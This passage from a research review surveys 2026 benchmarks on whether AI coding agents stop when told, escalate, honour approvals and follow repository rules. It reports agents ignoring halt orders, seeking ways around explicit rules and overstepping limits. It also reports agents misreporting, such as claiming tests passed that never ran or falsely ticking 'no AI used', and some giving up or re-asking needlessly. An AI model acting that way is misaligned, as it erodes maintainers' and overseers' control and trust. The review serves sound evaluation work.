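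This is strong evidence that the tool and its instructions together make agents stop sooner, since the tasks, faults and models were the same in both versions. But the researchers didn't test the two separately, so the improvement may come from the tool or from the message that leaving a task unfinished is acceptable. A team could try adding that message to its project instructions before building a tool.

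The effect also varied by model. With the tool, Kimi K2.5 reached the limit 73.3 percentage points less often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached it even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs and usually just marked its work as unverified.

The tool made agents give up too early in a few runs. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without producing a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's repair rate under temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Still, ten runs out of 1,632 is a small drawback compared with the reduction in unsafe requests.

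Chen and colleagues tried a stronger prompt for Qwen3-Coder 30B. When a program in the harness detected the telltale pattern of errors, it reminded the model to review what work remained possible and offered a partly completed help request. On 102 new tasks, the model escalated 42.5% of the time when it needed help, up from 16.3% without the reminders. The researchers also removed the fault after each accepted request, and the share of tasks the model went on to repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The reminders had no clear effect on tasks without faults.

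Some open-source projects require agents to hand certain steps over to a person, who then needs to know what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra, used as a judge, rated 74.1% of 3,149 help requests as sufficient to act on. Almost all described the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had made and whether it had tested them. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, and it rated its own requests highest. It wasn't shown which model had written each request, but it may still prefer its own style.

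### Stopping when told to

In those experiments, agents had to work out for themselves that they should stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) instead tested direct instructions to stay out or stop, sent by the server the agent was working on. Each instruction is a line of text in a fixed format, followed by an explanation. Like robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated programs to keep away, it cannot force the agent to comply.

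In one experiment, the agent had to check a server's free disk space. When it connected, the server displayed a notice that automated access was prohibited and that the agent should disconnect. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three runs and never withdrew. Without the notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice was clearly why they withdrew. They also distinguished it from milder notices only to slow down or take care, and never withdrew in the 176 runs where they saw one of those.

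Some models had more trouble stopping in the middle of a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to run several harmless checks on a server and write a summary. After the first or second command, an order to halt appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The agents didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. They mentioned the order in all 20 runs where it was a message, but in none of the 20 where it was in the output. In many runs they finished the checks, wrote the summary and then noted that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the order in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

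Almost all of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have long had successors. One later test with a simulated task included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped voluntarily in all 20 of its runs, and each of the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, did so in at most 5 of 20.

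It is debatable whether an agent disobeys when it ignores an order to halt that appears in a command's output. Developers want agents to distrust instructions in files and tool results, because attackers plant them there. An agent can't easily tell a genuine order from a planted one, and Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could also send the halt signal. Ignoring the same order is harder to defend when it arrives as a message in the conversation, but only the two OpenAI models were tested that way.

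A similar problem arose when the prompt said that the server's owner had authorized the disk check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs despite the notice, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. Either response could be right, depending on whether the owner's authorization overrides the notice. A protocol should specify who may stop the agent and through which channel, and a test should send the stop instruction that way.

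Munirathinam also had the harness end the run as soon as the halt text appeared in a tool result. This stopped all 120 runs, as the design guaranteed, whereas the same six models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. For an emergency stop, a team should rely on the harness. The agent's own response still matters when stopping safely takes judgment, for example when the agent is halfway through moving data and has to leave the database in a usable state.

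### Acting on a yes and a no

An agent that asks also has to respect the answer. In November 2026, Deng and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of runs based on an online shop's customer service. In each pair, the agent's request was approved in one run and rejected in the other.

| Model | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
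| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Another 72 rejection runs added pressure in the form of an urgent deadline, an outdated approval, other work to continue, or a business goal that favored the action. No model carried out the rejected action, and all completed the work they had permission to do.

In several of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked again about something the person had already approved. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol had approval for two cancellations, carried out one and then asked for permission to do the other. Not every repeated question is a mistake. In another case, GPT-6.1-Sol found a price difference in an exchange and checked with the person before continuing. Many customers would appreciate that check, even though the case counts as unfinished.

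DelegationBench shows a similar pattern. Pochampally answered every question from the agents with the same approval. When an agent had simply asked for permission, it then called the tool in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, it did so in only a third of cases, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "today or tomorrow?" Scoring every pause after an approval as a failure therefore penalizes some agents for the tester's unhelpful reply.

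More serious failures occurred outside the model. Deng and colleagues ran approved actions through several agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses.

- In CrewAI, half of 672 approved actions never happened after the run paused and resumed. The framework had saved the approval but didn't return to the step that was waiting for it.
- In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, only one went through in each of the three tasks tested.
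- In Agno, a person withdrew approval for a bank transfer and approved another instead. In all four such cases for each model, the framework executed the old transfer before it processed the new message.

The researchers also tested 59 publicly shared workflows for the automation tool n8n, without using any model. In four of them, the protected action went ahead after the person clicked "Reject". One published a social media post without checking which button the person had clicked.

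In these tests the models respected every rejection, but some of the software around them carried out rejected actions anyway. The cases came from customer service and public workflow templates chosen to reveal problems, so the rates don't apply to coding agents in general. If a log contains a rejection followed by the rejected action, either the model or the software could be the cause, so a tester should check whether the model issued the command before blaming it.

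### Obeying a rule or recognizing that it applies

Agents responded almost perfectly to rejections, yet agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped in a fifth of runs. One explanation is that agents usually obey a clear rule or answer but often fail to recognize when they need one. If so, teams should focus on writing explicit protocols and making it obvious when they apply.

Pochampally tested whether models follow explicit rules about when to ask for approval. In one case, the policy allows the agent to move a meeting if every participant is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The prompt gives all the facts, and the model has to call the tool or ask for approval. Three models had a balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100% on 96 such cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy when it should act and its accuracy when it should ask. None of the models took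 an action that required approval without asking. They also chose correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail benchmark.

One of the three was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its runs with tools. When it had explicit rules, it also had to call tools, but it asked whenever the rules required it. Having tools can't by itself explain why it asked so rarely without such rules. The lack of a rule is a more likely reason, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

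In a separate study, five models worked under a standing policy, such as one requiring approval before permanent deletion. They acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases. In the 268 runs where the person refused, no model carried out the action. Those runs came from only 12 task templates. The upper bound on the violation rate is 1.4% if all the runs are independent, but a more cautious calculation that counts each template as one observation gives 26%.

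Results for missing information fit the same explanation. DelegationBench includes 12 scenarios that plainly lack a necessary fact, and the ten models asked for it in all 600 trials. In HiL-Bench, agents had to discover the gaps while working on real code, and they resolved at most 36% of them. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, but the large difference suggests that agents have more trouble noticing missing information than asking for it.

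The experiments with and without written limits in the previous section support this as well, since overstepping fell sharply once the limit was explicit.

But a failure to recognize the situation can't explain every case. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 acknowledged an explicit rule and still looked for a way around it. In all 20 runs where a halt came as a message, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini noticed it and kept going. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes acknowledged that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Even when the harness pointed out the evidence, Qwen3-Coder 30B failed to escalate in more than half of the cases where it needed help. Most of these models are old or small, so the problem may be less common in current ones, but test designers shouldn't assume it has gone.

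The explicit-rule tests were also unusually easy. The rule, the facts and the decision all appeared in one short prompt, and the model had little else to do. A coding agent may read "ask before changing the production database" at the start of a run and then, two hundred commands later, run a script that changes the database as a side effect. To obey the rule, the agent has to remember it and recognize that the script will change the database. The 97.3% to 100% accuracy shows that models can apply a rule placed in front of them, but it is weak evidence of how they would do in a long run like this.

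Researchers could separate failures to recognize an approval gate from decisions to ignore it by using long coding tasks that always reach one. All agents would read the same rule at the start. In a random half of the runs, the harness would add a neutral notice just before the gate, stating that the next command changes the production database, without repeating the rule or blocking the command. If violations almost disappeared with the notice, the agents had mostly failed to recognize the gate. Agents that still ran the command without approval would have known what it did, so they had either ignored the rule or forgotten it. Repeating the rule in the notice in a third group of runs would show how many of these violations came from forgetting.

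## Experiments on rules written in a code repository

In most experiments so far, the rule was in the prompt or came up during the task. On a real project, an agent usually gets a request such as "fix this issue". The project's rules are somewhere in its files, so the agent has to find a rule before it can deliberately follow it.

Harnesses load certain files at the start of a session, typically AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent sees other files only if it opens them. Yang and colleagues describe the llama.cpp project, which has rules in both kinds of file. Its AGENTS.md contains the rules on when agents should refuse and when they should hand over to a person. The rules on disclosing AI use and verifying changes are in the contributing guidelines and the pull request template, where a human contributor would look.

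*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found instruction files for agents in 29 of 50 repositories. These files mostly contained development guidance, such as commands, coding conventions and test locations, and less often covered accountability and review. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, examined 34 AGENTS.md files and found that some only referred the agent to another file, which in one case didn't exist.

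### How RepoComplianceBench works

Yang and colleagues released RepoComplianceBench in July 2026 to test whether agents find and follow rules written in a repository. They collected 455 rules about AI contributions from 102 open-source communities and used four kinds: bans, handoffs to a person, requirements to disclose AI assistance, and requirements to verify a change by running certain checks. The benchmark pairs each of 106 issues from 49 repositories with one rule. All the issues are simple, self-contained bugs, so the results may not hold for longer work.

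The agent worked in a copy of the project from before anyone fixed the bug. An ordinary copy would include the later fix in its version history, where the agent could find it with a single command, so the researchers started each workspace from an empty repository and added only the old version and its earlier history. They also checked that the rule was already in the project at that time. Agents had normal network access, but the researchers discarded any run in which an audit found that the agent had looked up the fix.

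The agent has to produce commits and a pull request description. The researchers compared four conditions.

- Unaided: the agent gets the project as it was.
- Reminder: AGENTS.md also contains one sentence saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI contribution policy.
- Quotation: AGENTS.md contains the exact text of the rule.
- Feedback: if the agent broke the rule in its unaided run, it gets one message in the same session that names the rule and asks it to fix its submission.

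A program first establishes the facts it can read directly from the run record, such as whether a required check ran. An LLM judge then answers a fixed list of questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", citing evidence from the record for each answer in a form that a program can verify. If a citation fails verification, the run doesn't count as conforming. The agent's own account isn't enough to show that it conformed. When an agent wrote that "all tests pass" but its command log contained no such test, the researchers counted a violation. They calibrated the judge on runs that two of them had labeled independently, and a later random audit of its decisions found no errors.

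### Agents seldom look for the rules

The four agents were DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In 347 unaided runs, the rule was outside the automatically loaded files, and agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of them (3.5%). They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

An agent can comply with a rule it hasn't read. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of unaided runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4%. Agents almost never opened the policy files, so the gap probably reflects the models' different habits rather than obedience to the policy.

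SWE-CC, which Dang and colleagues released in October 2026, makes the rules easier to find. It adds commits and a pull request description to 500 existing bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source projects. The projects' documentation supplied 823 rules, each with its own checking program. Four models in two harnesses did every task under two conditions, for 8,000 runs in total. In both conditions, the agent was told to read the rules before starting any work. The prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines in one condition, and the rules were in a local file in the other.

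When given the web address, agents tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs and obtained some of the text in 12.6%. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs, but Kimi K2.5 tried in only 3.6%. More than half of all attempts failed, sometimes because the harness cut off long output or the agent couldn't handle unusual characters in the page.

Agents opened the local file in 91.6% of runs. To make this work in the other harness, mini-SWE-agent, the researchers had to lift a limit that removes the middle of any output longer than 10,000 characters. A team with a long rules file should check its own harness for such a limit, which could cut out the approval rule.

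### Whether agents keep the rules they are given

SWE-CC scores triggering, conformance and task success separately. These are the averages for the four models in OpenHands.

| | Web address | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| Triggered rules kept | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| Tasks resolved | 83.9% | 83.1% |

Providing the rules raised conformance by about nine percentage points and hardly affected whether the fix worked. Models that often did not open the rules file gained little. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it in every run and its conformance rose by 15.8 points, while Kimi K2.5 opened it in 42.6% of runs and gained 1.0 point.

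Even with the local file, agents in OpenHands broke about a third of the triggered rules. The paper's headline violation rate, 43.1%, is the average across both harnesses for runs with only the web address. It excludes about one in six triggered rules because the checking programs lacked the evidence to decide whether agents had followed them. If agents had followed all of those, the rate would be about 36%.

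RepoComplianceBench reports results separately for each kind of rule. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rule. The feedback rows also count runs that followed it without feedback.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
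| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
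| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues overstate these results in their abstract and introduction. GPT-5.5 refused to contribute in 3 of 30 runs when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 runs after feedback. Yet the abstract says that agents never refuse to contribute to projects with a ban under any condition. Reminders and quotations had almost no effect on verification, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure even after feedback. Yet the introduction says that a reminder, a quotation or feedback raises disclosure to 77–97% and verification to 90–100% across agents. With about 30 runs per cell, differences of one or two runs may be due to chance, but feedback clearly helped with verification and, for most agents, with disclosure.

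GPT-5.3-Codex did poorly on disclosure partly because it often named the wrong company. It and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both signed some of their pull requests as Claude. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. The harness has access to the name of the model it is running, so it could fill in the name automatically.

The handoff results come from only 9 or 10 valid runs per agent, and a result of 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%. The results are still worrying, because the agents probably had the rule in their context and still didn't hand over. The researchers used reminders and quotations only for the 87 issues whose rule wasn't already in an automatically loaded file. The other three kinds of rule account for at least 86 of these issues, so nearly all the handoff rules must have been in automatically loaded files.

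### Adding a step or giving up the work

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. They suggest training may be the reason, since it rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. The feedback results fit this well. After one feedback message, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the missing checks in all 27 runs where it had skipped them but withdrew a banned contribution in only 2 of 30.

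Other results fit less well. Running a check adds a step, yet quoting the verification rule in AGENTS.md left GPT-5.3-Codex at 8%. Reading the guidelines in SWE-CC also adds a step, and the prompt explicitly asked for it, but agents didn't try in 71% of runs with the web address. So agents often skip extra steps too, although they readily add one when someone points out that it's missing.

Unlike a disclosure rule, a ban also conflicts with what the user wants. The user has asked for a fix, and the project's rule bars this agent from contributing one. An agent that contributes anyway may be putting its user first. It could also argue that preparing a patch isn't the same as submitting it, since the user can still decide not to send it. RepoComplianceBench treats the finished commits and description as a submission, which seems a little harsh for the unaided runs. The argument is weaker after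 feedback, because the agent has been asked directly to withdraw. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs with feedback.

The timing of the instruction may also matter. In Munirathinam's server experiments, GPT-4o-mini withdrew when it was told to stop before it had started, but kept going when the instruction came partway through. Unlike refusing at the start, withdrawing after feedback means discarding finished work as well as giving up the task.

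Yang and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more reluctant to withdraw, but the evidence is thin. Of the two models they ran in Codex, the stronger one, GPT-5.5, withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and the weaker one in 2 of 30. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 was the only one of the four models that ever refused.

A larger experiment found no general resistance to prohibitions. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with several rounds of instructions. They placed the rules in the system prompt, tool and skill descriptions, project files or the user's messages, so the experiment didn't test whether agents would find them. Agents broke rules 23.8% of the time when the rules required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of the time when they forbade an action or set a maximum. If agents generally resisted prohibitions, the second rate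 should have been much higher.

I'd be tempted to call this a contradiction, but the two benchmarks measure different kinds of restraint.

Huang and colleagues give a rule against generating cache files as one example of a prohibition. An agent can obey that rule and still finish its task, but obeying a ban on AI contributions means not doing the task at all. An agent could therefore follow nearly every rule like the one on cache files and still violate every ban on AI contributions.

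The small difference between the two failure rates means little. An LLM judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues had a second model rejudge a subset, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of 116 verdicts (kappa 0.163). A gap as large as the one between refusing and verifying after feedback would probably still have been visible despite this disagreement.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, nine older models received pairs of conflicting style rules from different sources. They followed rules in project files about as often as rules in the user's messages, so agents don't seem to disregard a rule just because it comes from the project. They may disregard one when following it would keep them from doing what the user asked, but the experiment didn't include such a conflict.

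Prohibitions may also weaken over a long session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session and later asked for a long incident report. Mistral Large 3 followed a rule against bullet points in 73% of runs when the request came at turn 5 and in 33% when it came at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with results for each rule showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed almost all the rules throughout. Bullet points are more likely in a long report, and a model can copy the incident number from its earlier replies, so the result may not carry over to a rule such as "don't push to the main branch". The result is still a good reason to test prohibitions late in a run.

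To find out why agents don't refuse, researchers could keep the ban the same but vary whether it comes from the user or a project file, and whether the agent learns of it before starting a patch or after finishing one. If agents refused before starting but not after finishing, the finished patch would explain the failure to refuse. If they followed the ban when it came from the user but not when it came from the project file, a conflict between the user's instructions and the file's would be a better explanation.

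Yang and colleagues recommend that projects use controls outside the agent to enforce bans and handoffs, such as a required human review or an automated check that blocks the merge. This is sensible advice given the low refusal rates.

### Rules about authority and rules about style

Rules about authority determine who may decide or do something, unlike rules about style, which determine what the work should look like. Bans and handoffs are clearly about authority. Disclosure and verification rules are somewhere in between, since they give maintainers information they need to decide whether to accept a contribution.

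All of the rules in RepoComplianceBench are about AI contributions, but only 37 of the 823 rules in SWE-CC are. The table shows how often agents in OpenHands followed the rules in five of SWE-CC's eight categories.

| Rules about | Number of rules | Kept with web address | Kept with local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
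| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents followed most of the language rules whether or not they had the file, probably because they write in the usual style anyway. Commit conventions are harder to guess. For instance, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one. Agents followed these conventions much more often when a file listed them, which suggests that they readily obey a rule that takes little effort to follow.

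The low figure for AI contributions partly results from how Dang and colleagues score the rules. Eighteen checks, most of them in this category, require something of a human contributor, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully do this. The checks can return "violated" or "not triggered", but they have no test case for conformance, so an agent gets no credit for asking a person to certify the change. The researchers also excluded rules that depend on a second person or a review discussion, because their test environment had neither. An overall conformance rate from SWE-CC is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would respect an approval gate.

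Harness-IF has even less to do with authority. Its coding rules cover output, workflow, code style, conditional instructions, tool use and numerical limits. But it includes a control that would also be useful for testing authority rules. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without a given rule to see what models do by default, then used the results and some manual labels to identify rules that go against those defaults. All 12 models did worse on these rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A team testing an approval rule could likewise run its tasks without the rule. If the agent asks for approval just as often, the test hasn't shown that the rule has any effect.

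Research on real commits is similarly biased toward style. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories with the instruction files in force at the time. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, and they followed most instructions either consistently or never. Some of that split is due to small samples, because 26.3% of the instructions applied to only one commit and could only have a compliance rate of 0% or 100%.

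About three-quarters of the instructions that Voria and colleagues classed as checkable concerned implementation details, testing or documentation. Many instructions about process, such as "run the linter", did not qualify because they leave no trace in the changed files. "Ask before changing the database" would not qualify either, since the commit looks the same whether or not the agent asked.

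## Experiments that measure conformance and task success together

An agent can score well on a coding benchmark while breaking the protocol, or follow the protocol and score badly. Several experiments from 2026 measured conformance and task success on the same runs, so readers can estimate how often each case occurs and look for the reasons.

### The four possible results of a run

Suppose S is the task success rate, K is the share of runs in which the agent kept every rule, and x is the share of runs that succeeded but broke a rule. These three values determine the shares of runs that succeeded and kept every rule, failed but kept every rule, and failed and broke a rule.

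| | Kept every rule | Broke a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | S − x | x | S |
| Task failed | K − S + x | 1 − K − x | 1 − S |
| Total | K | 1 − K | 1 |

S and K don't determine x, but they limit it. Even if every conforming run succeeded, the remaining successes, S − K, would still have broken a rule. And x can't exceed the share of runs that succeeded or the share that broke a rule:

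```
max(0, S − K) ≤ x ≤ min(S, 1 − K)
```

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues. Each request includes rules, such as reproducing the bug before fixing it, changing files in only one folder, or reporting which commands the agent ran. Programs and an LLM judge check the code changes and the run record against these rules. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, completed 43.6% of the tasks and kept every rule in 19.0% of all tasks, completed or not. It therefore completed the task but broke a rule in at least 24.6% and at most 43.6% of its runs.

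For the other 18 combinations, Zhu and colleagues also report how often agents kept every rule in completed and in failed tasks, which settles the value of x. Their percentages for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode imply these counts:

| | Kept every rule | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 18 | 112 |
| Did not complete it | 23 | 205 |

GPT-5.4 completed the task but broke a rule in 31.3% of its runs. It kept every rule in 13.8% of the tasks it completed and 10.1% of those it failed. Across the 18 combinations, the average difference between these two rates was only 1.74 percentage points, so a working fix is very weak evidence that the agent kept the rules. If task success and rule-keeping were as weakly related for Claude Opus 4.8, it would complete the task but break a rule in about 35% of its runs.

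The standard is strict because a task has almost ten checks on average, and forgetting one line of the final report counts as much as breaking a public interface. When two rules conflict and the agent correctly follows the more important one, the run still counts as breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of individual checks. If its failures had been spread independently over all runs, it would have passed every check in only about 3% of tasks, so the failures must have clustered in some runs.

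ANCHOR's rules also concern engineering practice more than authority. More than half are about workflow, testing, or how much of the code the agent may change. Some of the workflow rules require the user's confirmation, but ANCHOR does not report results for these separately, so 24.6% is not an estimate of how often agents skip approval.

Agents satisfied 46.7% of the checks that one step came before another, compared with 58.1% of the checks that several requirements held together. The first result is more relevant here because an approval gate is also a rule about order. The true rate for order checks may be below 46.7%, because the LLM judge sometimes passed runs with the steps in the wrong order. It also agreed less well with engineers on order and priority (kappa 0.69) than on other checks.

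### Keeping the rules but failing the task

The opposite result, a failed task with no rule broken, is also common. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks, such as handling refunds and bookings, none of which involve coding. Of these tasks, 165 include at least one prohibition: a tool the agent must not call, a record it must not change, or another customer's details that it must not use. To succeed, the agent must also do the permitted work correctly.

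| Result on the 165 tasks with prohibitions | Runs |
|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 1,764 (66.8%) |
| Broke no prohibition but failed another requirement | 644 (24.4%) |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 (8.8%) |

The agent broke no prohibition in 73.5% of the 876 failures, so treating every failure as disobedience would misclassify most of them.

A team could make the opposite mistake by treating all of the 91.2% of runs that broke no prohibition as evidence that the model respects the rules. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be missing because the model rejected it, because the model failed to act at all, or because the necessary tool was never available at that point. Only a rejection is evidence of respect for the rule, so a tester should calculate K only from runs that triggered the rule.

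### Tests examine the result and ignore the path

The simplest reason for the gap between the scores is that most tests don't check how the agent worked. In ANCHOR, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 37.4% of tasks in OpenCode and 37.7% in Cline, so a benchmark that reported only success would show nearly the same result for both. The model kept every rule in 12.3% of its runs in OpenCode and 9.2% in Cline. It passed 67.9% of the individual checks in OpenCode and 62.9% in Cline.

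Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks without the added rules. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, adding the rules raised the completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. An agent's completion rate can stay the same because the rules are easy to follow or because the agent ignores them, and you can't tell which from the completion rate alone. Similarly, in SWE-CC, giving agents the project's rules in a local file raised conformance but hardly affected whether their fixes worked.

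A tester needs to check the final state as well as the sequence of events. In one run described by Banerjee and colleagues, an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed. The mistake was visible only in the customer's loyalty balance, which showed 310 points instead of 155. An agent can break an approval rule in the same way if it asks properly, gets a yes and then applies the change twice.

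*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tries to score the process an agent follows. It checks the run records of 11 agents on 200 tasks from three coding benchmarks for eleven kinds of defect, such as repeated steps or outdated material left in the model's context. It also reports a rate of "fragile success", which roughly means succeeding through a poor process. This rate ranged from 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 20.2% for Qwen3 Coder Plus in OpenCode. The harness made a difference here too, with GPT-5.4 at 11.7% in Codex and 14.6% in OpenCode.

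ProcCtrlBench also has a "control preservation" score, which He and colleagues call a proxy. It combines five properties: whether a person could understand the run, interrupt it, correct it, reverse it, and take decisions back from the agent. The agents had no protocol to follow, and the main results give only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether an agent handed over a decision when it should have. For all 11 agents, the control preservation score is also within about 0.013 of the overall process score, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it adds little to that score, which depends largely on matters like repeated steps.

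### A correct stop counts as a failure

A benchmark can fail an agent for stopping correctly, as in the slow-query example. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. It presents a language for writing software development protocols with gates that an agent can't skip. Work under such a protocol can end in a correct result, an unnoticed defect, or a halt while the agent waits for a person. An automatic benchmark with no person to respond counts both the halt and the unnoticed defect as failures.

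Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and would get 60 right. A gate stops 45 of the runs, including 35 that would have produced a defect.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 60 | 50 |
| Unnoticed defects | 40 | 5 |
| Halted for a person | 0 | 45 |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 50% |

Many teams would gladly review 45 halted tasks to avoid 35 hidden defects, but halting them lowers the benchmark score by ten points. Prifti and colleagues conclude that a hard gate can only lower the score on such a benchmark if it stops at least one run that would have succeeded. This conclusion assumes that nobody can answer the agent when it stops. If the benchmark includes a simulated approver, as AuthorizationBench does, the agent can get an answer and finish the task.

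Their own experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with hidden tests, so they turned the hard stops off. The rule was to make the smallest change that fixes the bug. In one condition, the agent had the rule only as text in its prompt. In another, a second model checked each patch against the rule and returned it for revision up to four times. The text alone made no significant difference. In four rounds of the experiment, the checks raised the success rate by 13.6 to 20.4 percentage points over the text alone. In the largest round, with 191 tasks, the rate rose from 50.3% to 67.0%. The paper reports a gain of 14 to 22 points over ordinary prompting, which is a little generous because the gain in one round was 9.5 points and could have been due to chance.

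Prifti and colleagues then ran the same cycle of checks and revisions without their protocol software. When they scored both versions together, the success rate was 59.7% without the software and 60.7% with it. So the improvement came from the feedback, and the guarantee that no step can be skipped added nothing measurable. The experiment is good evidence that checking and revising helps an agent fix bugs. But the rule concerned the quality of the patch and no person approved anything, so the experiment can't show whether an approval gate is worth having. The researchers acknowledge that this would take evidence from real use.

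### Benchmarks usually run with open permissions

Many coding benchmarks let the agent do almost anything inside the test environment, including running commands as administrator and downloading files from any website. Few companies would allow this. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how task success changes when the operating system enforces tighter limits. Its Boundary-Bench software adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. At the strictest level, the agent has no administrator rights, can write only to a few folders, and can reach only 205 listed internet domains. The study tested 12 agents, each a model in a particular harness, with three attempts at every task.

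All 12 agents succeeded less often and cost more per task under the strictest limits. The table shows the extremes.

| Model | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 kept most of its task success but cost far more to run, while GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose little and its task success fell sharply. A company with tight controls would learn little about this trade-off from a ranking made with open permissions.

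Part of the loss comes from tasks that cannot be solved within the limits. Davidovich and colleagues checked every task and found seven of these. Six instruct the agent to write to a protected system location, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked website. On the other 82 tasks, the losses were smaller, from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Some of the benchmark's tests also rejected permitted solutions. In one task, agents working under the limits built the database program SQLite in their own workspace, but the test checked only the usual system locations and failed every attempt. Correcting the test raised that task's success rate from 0% to 80.6%. A team that adds restrictions to an existing benchmark should check that its tests accept permitted solutions before attributing failures to the agents.

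The seven impossible tasks could help test conformance if a team wrote the same restrictions into a protocol but didn't enforce them. An agent that passed any of those tasks must have broken the protocol, since no permitted solution exists. The right response is to stop and tell a person what access the task needs, which the benchmark would count as a failure. An agent that always followed the restrictions could pass at most 82 of the 89 tasks (92.1%), so a higher score would prove a violation.

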